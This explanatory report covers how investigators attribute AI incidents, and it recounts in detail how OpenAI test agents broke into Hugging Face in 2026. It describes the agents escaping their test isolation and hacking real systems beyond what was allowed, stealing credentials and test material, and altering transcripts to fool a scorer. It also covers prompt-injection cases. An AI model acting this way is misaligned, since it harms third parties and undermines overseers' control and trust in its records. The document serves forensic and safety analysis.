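# Determining the Cause and Culprit of an AI Incident

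## What investigators have to establish after an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to real harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses this definition, which comes from the OECD. It covers harm to people's health or legal rights, to property, communities or the environment, and to the running of critical infrastructure. Attribution means linking an incident to the person, organisation, state or system that produced it.

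Research on how to investigate AI incidents is young. In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) consider a confirmed incident whose perpetrator is unknown and ask whether the AI system caused it, and why. They invented their case study because they knew of no publicly disclosed AI system that was malicious by design. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) were able to examine a popular product, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw. They see the central difficulty as comparing what the system did with what its user asked for, knew about or meant.

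### An invented outage

Suppose a regional power company lets an AI agent plan the maintenance of its network. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act over many steps. At each step, it reads information, chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result. This agent can read the sensors on the power lines, write work orders and send commands to the software that opens and closes circuit breakers. The power company is the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and sets its task. Another firm, the provider, runs the model on its computers and holds the records of calls to the model.

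At ten past two one July night, eleven breakers open within four minutes and 90,000 households lose power. By the following evening the investigators know this much:

- The commands to open the breakers came from the agent's own account, with a valid password.
- At midnight someone had logged in to the agent's console under a maintenance contractor's name, from an address abroad.
- The agent's task list for the night included an order to bring down the load on an overheating northern line.
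- Two days earlier the vendor of the control software had installed an update.
- The agent's transcript, the record of its run with inputs, outputs and tool use, sits on a server that the outage damaged.

A criminal or an intelligence service could have used the contractor's password to tell the agent to open the breakers, and both could have left the same traces. The agent could also have opened the breakers on its own as the quickest way to reduce the load, although its instructions required an engineer's approval for any switching. Or the update could have renumbered the breakers, so that a routine command to test eleven spare ones opened eleven live ones.

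All five facts are consistent with each of the four explanations. If the update caused the outage, the foreign login was just the contractor checking his shifts from a hotel. An intruder could also have caused it, in which case the update was one of dozens that year and unrelated to the outage.

The transcript would help most, especially if it includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting or answering. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. Such reasoning is often incomplete, though. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw stores whatever the provider sends back, which for some leading models is a summary. If the intruder used his own agent, it may have run on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. No provider would then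 have a record of it.

### Four explanations

The four stories illustrate four kinds of explanation. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately used an AI system to cause. A state operation is harmful activity that a government carries out, directs or controls. Autonomous action is a harmful step that a model took without a human asking for it. A software fault is a defect or wrong setting that causes harm without a hostile actor or a harmful choice by a model.

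Misuse, state operation, autonomous action and software faults are mostly answers to different questions. To establish misuse, investigators have to determine a person's purpose, and to establish state operation, whom that person works for. To establish autonomous action, they compare what an agent did with what it was instructed to do. To find a software fault, they check whether the equipment did what the commands called for.

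Several explanations of an incident can be true at once. Suppose officers of a foreign intelligence service use the contractor's password and tell the agent to copy the network's plans. To open a locked file, the agent restarts a control server, which nobody asked it to do, and a faulty update makes the restarted server open the breakers. The incident is then a state operation, a misuse of the agent and an autonomous action. It does not count as a software fault in the strict sense, because a hostile actor was involved, but the power would have stayed on without the defect.

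Published classifications overlap in the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), sorts severe risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does not know that harm will follow. The paper's example of a mistake, which is close to the invented outage, is an agent running a power grid that overloads a line and burns it out, unaware that the line needs maintenance. A fourth area, structural risks, covers harm that arises from interactions among many parties, where no single one is at fault. Shah and colleagues warn that the four areas do not cover every risk and can overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its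 own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly distinguishes malfunctions that are misalignment from "pure malfunctions". Both schemes are hard for an investigator to apply because they depend on what happens inside the model. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they use a very expansive notion of knowing, which includes even an "instinctive" bias picked up in training. The definition of autonomous action depends on whether a human asked for a step, which is easier to check because requests usually leave a record. The agent on the grid is a borderline case under this definition, since somebody asked it to choose the loads but nobody asked it to burn out a line. That case is better treated as an error within the task than as a departure from it.

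Mia Hoffmann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University started from cases. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, drew on more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection built on press reports, and found six ways in which harm comes about. Three are intentional:

- harm by design, where the developer built the system to do harm;
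- misuse, where a user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions;
- attacks on AI systems, where a third party makes the system misbehave.

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and bias;
- failures of human oversight, where the person who should have caught a problem did not;
- integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone has put it.

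Hoffmann then applied the scheme to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them. In 48, she could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders generally cannot see which model a system uses. The scheme has no separate category for a model that goes beyond its instructions, so such a case would presumably count as an AI failure, as would a miscalculated benefit payment.

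Hoffmann also treats intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle. In borderline cases, she presumes the harm was unintended unless there is evidence to the contrary. That rule is sensible for counting incidents, but in an investigation it would benefit anyone who can make an attack look like an accident. Schneider and Breitinger give an example in which a person buys a delivery drone, changes its objective so that it drops its parcel on a victim, and then restores the original objective for the police to find.

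The explanation investigators settle on determines who has to act and how fast. After a misuse, the police look for a person and the provider closes an account. A state operation is a matter for foreign ministries and security services, and governments differ in how they respond. If the model acted on its own, every other company running it immediately has the same problem, and only the developer can correct the model. A fault in the update puts the vendor's other customers at risk and requires a patch. These remedies are not interchangeable. For example, if an intruder has a working password to a power company's systems, patching the software does not keep the intruder out. As Hoffmann points out, security measures can reduce misuse and attacks but do not prevent integration harm, and better testing does not fix weak human oversight.

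### The ladder of questions

Since the explanations answer different questions, it helps to take the questions one at a time, starting with those that records can settle:

1. What happened?
2. Which machine and which model did it?
3. Whose account did it run under?
4. What had anyone told it to do?
5. Why did it do more, or less, than that?
6. Who is responsible?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, rebuilt the timeline of an intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model had driven it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Likewise, the investigators of the outage have two accounts, the agent's and the contractor's, but cannot tell from either one who was using it.

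Investigators have to establish what instructions the agent received. Besides the last message someone typed, these include the operator's standing instructions, task lists, stored memories and any text the agent read along the way. Users may see none of these other sources. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

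A transcript can also mislabel who wrote a message. When OpenClaw hands part of a job to a helper agent, the helper's transcript records the main agent's message as though a user had written it. An investigator who had only that transcript would conclude that a human gave the order.

To compare an agent's instructions with its actions, Gruber and Hilgert propose that investigators place each action on a scale: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. If all eleven breakers in the outage feed the northern line, opening them was a drastic interpretation of the order to reduce that line's load. If some are at the other end of the network, that order cannot explain why they were opened.

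Explaining the gap is harder. Ezell and colleagues look for three complementary kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors are the conditions and inputs the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are failures in how it observed, understood, decided or acted. If the power company's agent had acted alone, all three might apply: training that rewarded quick results, access to breakers that it did not need for maintenance planning, and a misreading of the rule about approval. A model given identical inputs may take different steps, so Gruber and Hilgert caution that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a single explanation of the output.

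Responsibility for an incident extends beyond the agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, recommends that investigators also examine the institutional choices around a deployment, such as whether the interface's design gave users a false idea of what the agent could do. This follows the practice in aviation, where investigators trace a technical failure back through maintenance schedules, training and failures of communication. At the power company, investigators would ask who gave a planning tool the power to open breakers and why a contractor's password was enough to reach it. The provider, the operator, the vendor and the contractor may each be partly responsible.

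### Intent and instructions

Two of these matters, what the humans intended and whether the model followed its instructions, are easy to confuse. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks in *The AI risk repository* and found that the same word often described different problems. Their causal scheme, also set out in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, has one field for whether a human or an AI caused the risk and another for whether the outcome was intentional. Each field also has a third value for unclear cases, which fits most incidents on the first day. A similar division for single incidents gives four cells.

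| | The model kept to its instructions | The model went beyond its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **A human intended harm** | Misuse or a state operation, with the agent as a tool. Hard case: a hijacked customer-service agent | Misuse or a state operation, with autonomous action on top. Hard case: a state's agent that exceeds its orders |
| **No human intended harm** | A software fault, or a bad order in good faith | Autonomous action. Hard case: a careless test that reaches real systems |

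The first case is the state's agent, which a government sends to spy on the power company and which cuts the power. The case sits in the upper right because the officers intended one harm and got another. Hoffmann notes that systems designed for harm can also fail and do more of it than anyone wanted. The government may well protest that it never ordered an outage. That could be true, but the government would naturally say the same if it had ordered one, and it probably holds the transcript that would settle the question.

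The hijacked agent works for a shop. A customer's message contains planted instructions to send out other customers' addresses, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent follows them. This isn't autonomous action, because a human asked for it, although one could argue for the right-hand column because the agent broke the shop's rules. Counting every instruction the agent received, including planted ones, ensures that investigators consider the attacker. The shop and the provider may still have to explain why the trick worked.

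In the careless test, engineers tell an agent to break into practice computers and it breaks into real ones. If they typed in a real address by mistake, the agent followed instructions and the case belongs on the left of the table. If the agent left the test environment in search of a shortcut, the case belongs on the right. OpenAI reported a case of the second kind in July 2026, in which models trying to solve a hacking test with certain safeguards switched off got around their isolation controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody at OpenAI intended this, but the bottom row of the table includes recklessness as well as bad luck. To tell the two apart, investigators have to examine what the people running a test knew about its risks beforehand.

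## How the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was traced to OpenAI

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face investigated but did not identify the culprit. OpenAI did not start the investigation that found the source until July 19, when an alert pointed to agents misbehaving on its own research network. It connected those agents with the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

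### What Hugging Face knew

Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to separate real threats from routine noise, and in the week of July 13 it linked several signals that together pointed to an intrusion. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it was sure that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign. The system had taken many thousands of small actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and had moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It looked to the company's staff as if it had been built on a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) for security research.

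Hugging Face did not know which model was involved. It suggested that the model might have been either a commercial one that someone had jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or an open-weight one with no restrictions. The company had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement.

Both guesses assume that an outsider obtained a model and aimed it at Hugging Face, which would make the incident misuse or a state operation. Press coverage suggested the same. On July 20, Fortune (2026) counted the case among the first few documented attacks by autonomous AI, alongside Jadepuffer, a ransomware agent the security company Sysdig described earlier that month. Nobody had publicly suggested that a developer might have lost track of its own model during a test.

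### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI had its first warnings weeks before the intrusion. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board on an internal server that supplies software packages. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.

On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep (a scan for ways into other machines) inside the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the sweep to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They also found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The responders had attributed the activity correctly two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but they underestimated how much it mattered.

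The package server failed late on July 4 under the volume of agent traffic. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised user account and other evidence of an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of this response did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these episodes as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

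After Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. By then, people at OpenAI knew of an attack by a swarm of agents, apparently running on a security-research harness, but did not recognise it as their own.

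The alert that eventually led OpenAI to the source of the intrusion came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, six days after the intrusion had ended. It concerned unusual requests involving access permissions on OpenAI's own research systems, which agents were by then attacking. Responders linked the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, but they still had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

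| Date (2026) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | No known suspicion | One team sees the message board and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | No known suspicion | Responders trace a network scan to an ExploitGym run and let it continue |
| July 5–7 | No known suspicion | Responders find a compromised package server and rebuild it; evaluations resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break in; staff detect and contain the intrusion that week | No known alert about the attack on Hugging Face |
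| July 16 | The company discloses an attack by an autonomous agent, model unknown | Staff learn of the breach from the disclosure |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks, as a customer, about its data | Nobody suspects the company's own agents |
| July 19 | The culprit is still unknown | An alert leads responders to ExploitGym agents attacking internal systems |
| July 20 | Staff recognise items that OpenAI describes | Responders conclude that the two cases are probably one |
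| July 21 | The culprit becomes public | The company discloses that its models were responsible |

### The match of July 20

While investigating the alert, OpenAI's responders found that agents had been storing files in an account on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials. On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response to the intrusion. As Willison points out, this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible.

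At this stage, OpenAI considered it only possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident. That caution was justified, because the strength of a shared credential as evidence depends on where it came from. The agents had used some Hugging Face user credentials that were already exposed on the internet, and two unrelated intruders could easily have found those. They had also taken production credentials from inside Hugging Face's servers, which a second intruder would be much less likely to have. OpenAI does not say in its report which kind the two replaced credentials were.

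Hugging Face then supplied two more pieces of evidence. The first was a hostname, the network name of a machine, that had come up in its investigation and belonged to OpenAI's package server. This placed an OpenAI machine in the attack but did not by itself show that OpenAI's agents were behind it, since a criminal group that had broken into OpenAI could have routed its traffic through the same server.

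The other link was the Organization 1 account. By itself, the account was weak evidence of identity, because it belonged to an ordinary user of the platform whose login details had leaked, and anyone who found them could have used it. It mattered because both companies had found it independently. OpenAI had followed the files outward from its compromised server, while Hugging Face had followed the attacker's traces back from the break-in.

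Each of the three items had a possible innocent explanation, but all three together were much harder to explain that way, especially since OpenAI could check them against its own records of what its agents had done. By the end of the day, OpenAI judged that the activity was likely related to the breach and told Hugging Face.

In its public disclosure on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That describes the July 19 alert accurately enough, but connecting the activity to Hugging Face required records from both companies. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released that month, and a more capable unreleased model. In August, it reported that the unreleased model, an internal research prototype, had been the main driver.

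The companies' accounts leave some uncertainty about timing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cites a Reuters report that investigators found the evidence in OpenAI's logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19. Reuters attributed the delay partly to the amount of data, since OpenAI usually tests several advanced models at once. According to the same report, Hugging Face went to the FBI before it heard from OpenAI. The FBI declined to comment for Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, so it is unclear how far any official investigation had got.

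### What the victim could reconstruct

On July 27, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a detailed technical timeline of the attack. Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13.

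Much of this was possible because Hugging Face's team, while stopping the intrusion, retrieved some of the agents' logs from a sandbox on another company's infrastructure. The agents had used the sandbox as a base for the attack. The team matched the logged commands with records from Hugging Face's own servers. Commercial models had refused much of the work, so the team used an open-weight model to decipher most of the encrypted material.

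The outside logs were so valuable because Hugging Face's internal logs alone would probably have shown little of the preparation. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on July 9, 1,135 on July 10, 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. More than a quarter of these fall on the first two days, before the agents were inside the company's production systems. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes the company as saying that the agents spent roughly two and a half days within its own infrastructure.

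The recovered material was also hard to interpret. According to SANS, which trains security professionals, the logged events were mixed with the agents' monologues and with benchmark code that resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face had to separate the agents' successful actions from the failed ones, which were the majority, and from activity that looked like a decoy.

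Much of what Hugging Face inferred was right. OpenAI's records confirmed that agents had carried out the intrusion without a person directing them. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, relays the Hugging Face team's view that a human could have found and used the same weaknesses and that the main difference was speed. The guess about a security-research harness was also close, since the agents were taking a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face's July 16 statement that no usage policy constrained the attacker was true in practice, because OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

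Hugging Face was wrong about the kind of model. The main one was a prototype that only a small number of OpenAI's staff used, not a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. Hugging Face could not have told the difference from what it had recovered by July 16, which shows that a long record of an attacker's actions may contain very little information about the attacker's identity.

The choice of targets was a better clue. According to the July 27 summary, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. But by then it had been working with OpenAI for a week, and OpenAI had already given the same explanation publicly, so the two statements are not independent evidence.

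Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had access to OpenAI's transcripts, later revised that explanation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They also found roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack, whereas Hugging Face had written about "the agent". About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the internal prototype and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the investigators could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

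OpenAI's records also showed that on May 26, agents in an unrelated research workload had used exposed Hugging Face user credentials to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but investigators benefit from knowing that agents from the same company had already been on the victim's platform without authorisation.

One gap remains at the fourth question on the ladder, what anyone had told the agents to do. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions permitted only one specific way of solving each task. But Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the actual prompt. The public therefore has only a description of the instructions from people who studied the case.

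### How much depended on luck

The agents finished with Hugging Face on July 13. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only because agents later attacked OpenAI's systems and set off an alert there. OpenAI treats those attacks as separate from the chain of events that led to the breach. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI would have been left with Hugging Face's public description, which it had already read without recognising its own agents.

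The alert could also have come too late. Less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised it. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor its models' chain of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it when it already knew what to look for.

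#### If OpenAI had kept no records

If OpenAI had deleted the output of its test runs as soon as they were scored, the hostname and the staging account might well still have led Hugging Face to OpenAI. But they would not have shown whether OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack or someone had hijacked an OpenAI server to do it, and OpenAI itself might not have known.

The transcripts and the saved message board rule out the hijacking explanation. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set of transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This directly links the planning of the attack to particular test runs, which nobody outside OpenAI could have done. Some agents had altered small parts of their transcripts,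 but the alterations the investigators found were small tests.

The security company HiddenLayer investigated the intrusion without such records. Its *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) relies only on material that the agents had left in two public Hugging Face repositories. The researchers catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them, covering about eight and a half hours on July 11 and 12. The files included tools, command output and stolen data.

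The researchers could reconstruct parts of the operation command by command, but they could learn very little from the tools about who had built them. The toolkit included both carefully constructed encryption and a crude eight-line script for stealing credentials, made on the same day. Analysts often judge an attacker by the best tool they find, which would have been unreliable here. The toolkit was also much broader than a search for test answers required, and nothing in the files distinguished it from the toolkit of an attacker with wider aims. The researchers thought the files could not show intent.

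They did find clues to the benchmark. One set of files contained the remains of an earlier agent's security evaluation, including its private strategy notes and session transcript. A search tool had searched the cluster for the benchmark suite's name. Someone with only these files could reasonably have suspected a test that had gone wrong. But HiddenLayer published on July 31, ten days after OpenAI had come forward, when the importance of such clues was easier to see. Before July 21, an investigator would also have had to consider a false flag, evidence planted to make someone else look guilty. Even if the investigator had correctly guessed that it was a test, every organisation that runs the benchmark would have remained a suspect.

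#### If OpenAI had stayed silent

By the evening of July 20, OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, because Hugging Face already knew about the match. To keep the matter secret, OpenAI would have had to avoid the conversation, for instance by cleaning up its own network and doing nothing about the stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced at least two of those credentials.

Hugging Face could then have followed the trail by itself, but it led first to people who had done nothing wrong. The staging account belonged to someone whose login details had leaked. The outside sandbox belonged to a customer of the cloud computing company Modal, whose own platform was not compromised. A police request for connection records might have led from there to OpenAI's server. Much would also have depended on whether anyone recognised the hostname, and OpenAI does not say in its report whether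 Hugging Face had done so before July 20.

In the meantime, an attack by criminals or a state would have remained the obvious explanation. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. In that case, a Chinese hostname in Hugging Face's logs would have been equally consistent with a state operation, a criminal using a Chinese server, and an accident at the company. If the company had then said nothing, investigators would have had little reason to favor the accident.

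A company in OpenAI's position has reasons to keep quiet. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company within weeks of the disclosure. But OpenAI's openness may have encouraged other companies to disclose incidents. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Until then, the companies had either not noticed these cases or not disclosed them.

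#### If the model had been open-weight

An attacker could have run the same kind of operation with an open-weight model on rented or stolen machines. No provider would then have held a transcript, and no company's monitoring would have raised an alert on July 19. Hugging Face would have had its own logs, whatever it recovered from the outside sandbox, and a server name that might lead only to a rental account under a false identity. Hugging Face could still have described the attack in almost as much detail as it did on July 27, but the model and the person running it could have stayed unknown indefinitely.

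OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, so this version of the case is likely to come up. But the difficulty of tracing an incident depends only partly on the model's licence. In July, OpenAI was the developer, provider and operator, so it held all the decisive records. If a university had lost control of an open-weight model in the same way during testing, investigators could have solved the case just as well from the university's logs, provided that it had kept them and was willing to come forward. A criminal using the same model would have good reason to delete the logs.

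## Securing records and getting access to them

Most of the evidence from an AI incident can disappear without anyone trying to destroy it. Programs overwrite their logs, agents revise their own notes, and providers replace one version of a model with the next. The rule in ordinary computer forensics is to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this rule to AI systems. Its list starts with the memory of the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite, and ends with the training data and the records of where the data came from.

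The evidence that lasts longest is often the best evidence of why a model did something, but the developer usually holds it. Victims and operators are closer to the short-lived evidence, but they can save much of it only if someone turned on recording beforehand.

### Who holds which records

The table combines this ranking with the records that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping and the ones that Gruber and Hilgert found on a computer running OpenClaw.

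| Record | Usual holder | How long it lasts | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the chips while the model runs | Provider | Moments | Why the model gave an output, though current tools can rarely recover it |
| Full text the model received at each step | Provider or operator | Lost with the request unless someone logs it | What anyone had told the agent to do |
| Provider's log of prompts and answers | Provider | Set by policy; 30 days by default at Anthropic in 2025 | Which requests reached the model, and from which account |
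| Transcript, including tool calls | Operator | Until someone erases it; OpenClaw keeps it even after a user deletes the session | What the agent did, and often how it interpreted its task |
| Running logs of the agent software | Operator | 24 hours in OpenClaw | Which tools the agent had, and whether someone edited the transcript |
| Memory, settings and stored documents | Operator | Change as the agent works | What the agent knew and had permission to do |
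| Login and account records | Operator, provider, messaging services | Depends on the company | Whose account it was |
| Network and cloud logs | Victim, operator, hosting companies | Depends on the company; live traffic needs capture at the time | Which machines took part |
| Model version, settings and change log | Provider | Stable if the provider keeps them | Which model it was, and whether a recent change altered its behaviour |
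| Weights and training data | Developer | The most stable of all | Whether training produced the behaviour |

Ezell and colleagues also matched records to the kinds of cause they can reveal. Prompts and web pages show the conditions an agent faced, and change logs show how its developers built it. The model's written reasoning, actions, and timestamps can help identify every kind of cause, so the log of an agent's activity is usually the first thing to secure.

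To find out what traces an agent leaves, Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine and carried out one action at a time, copying the disk after each. They then compared the copies to see which files had changed. The transcript held the most evidence. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from the index, so an investigator who knows where to look can still read it.

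Other files are much less durable. Early in its startup, OpenClaw deletes running logs that are more than 24 hours old, so an investigator who restarts the agent two days after an incident to test it could destroy the incident's logs. These logs are worth saving quickly because they record tool calls separately from the transcript. A call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. By default, entries in OpenClaw's register of helper agents become due for deletion 60 minutes after it creates them.

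OpenClaw doesn't save the full text that the model received at each step, which is probably the most serious gap. Gruber and Hilgert could partly reconstruct that text from memory files and old settings. But the transcript records changes to a memory file only when the agent makes them, not when a person edits the file by hand. In the invented outage at the power company, an intruder with the contractor's password could have added a line to the agent's notes by hand, and the idea would then seem to have come from the agent.

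If the transcript on the power company's damaged server can't be recovered, the provider's copy of the prompts and answers could replace much of it. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept such data for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. But OpenAI and Anthropic both offered approved customers agreements under which the provider normally stored nothing. A power company might well want such an agreement for security, but it would then have no second copy after the outage.

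Ezell and colleagues propose a compromise between privacy and investigation. Developers would keep complete logs for a limited period and extend that period if someone opens an investigation. The period would be longer from the start for agents that handle money, have access to users' accounts, or work with dangerous material. They recommend that public incident reports include redacted logs and the exact model version. This seems about right, although a fixed period only helps if somebody notices the incident before the period ends.

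Even complete logs of the model can leave out what happened in its tools. For example, screenshots from an agent working in a web browser won't show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it. For the outage, that would mean recording the position and numbering of the breakers as well as the commands.

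### What investigators can conclude with more or less access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by what the investigator can get at:

- White-box access means having the model's weights, its training data and the software that produced it. Normally only the developer has all of this.
- Grey-box access covers what surrounds the model in use, such as logs, prompts, stored documents and records of tool calls. A company that deploys someone else's model is typically in this position.
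- Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and timing. A regulator usually starts here and depends on others for anything more.

They illustrate the difference with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone might have poisoned the examples used to fine-tune the model (train it further), planted a false document in the firm's files, or put a malicious instruction in a message. The other possible causes are an update to the model and weak controls on the transaction tool.

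The provider can trace the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples, a finding that Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade as high confidence. The firm can show that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that its transaction checks ran as configured, which they grade as medium confidence. The regulator at first sees only the harmful outputs. By experimenting on a stand-in model, it can show that the harm was systematic, but it cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused it. They grade this finding as low confidence. The regulator later learns that the provider has already updated the model.

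The comparison is useful, but the grades are assumed for a made-up case, and nobody has yet tested the method on a set of real investigations. The provider's high grade looks generous. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that techniques for tracing behaviour to training data are approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce. The provider in their example also admits that its own training data was at fault, which makes the finding more believable. If it had blamed the firm's documents, neither the firm nor the regulator could have checked its analysis of the model.

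Full access does not guarantee an explanation either. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had the weights, the training data and the change log, but according to Ezell and colleagues, it could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem.

EchoLeak is at the other extreme. Researchers found this weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. A hidden instruction in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. From public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could establish that Copilot's filters had missed both the instruction and the leak, but not whether the model had mistaken the instruction for a genuine request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the prompts, the model's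 reasoning and the change log for Microsoft's fix.

Outside investigators may also be testing a different model from the one that did the harm, because a provider can update or retire a model without announcing it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped record that ties a particular output to the exact model, settings and stored documents behind it. No such system is in general use. A regulator who tests the power company's agent three weeks after the outage has to trust the provider's word that nothing has changed. Even when the version is known, an agent may behave differently from one run to the next. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes scheduled a task and sometimes added a line to a notes file. Failing to reproduce an incident is therefore weak evidence that the model was not responsible.

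### Records that mislead

Wijk and colleagues have had the best outside view of a real case. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked with them under contract. They examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. Their access was mostly grey-box and went far beyond what Hugging Face or any other outsider had. Their report also describes in some detail how such records can be flawed.

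#### Transcripts that agents had altered

The agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, so that the recorded tool use did not match what had happened. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 96 such transcripts, but the true number is probably higher because their automated search missed some cases they knew about. At least a fifth of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering. The investigators found no sign that an agent had rewritten earlier parts of a transcript. But they could not rule out changes subtler than the small tests they had seen, because a good enough alteration would leave no trace.

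The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved each task in the permitted way, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. They were apparently trying to fool the scorer, not investigators. That motive matters for judging the agents, but a transcript altered to fool a scorer would mislead a human reader just as well.

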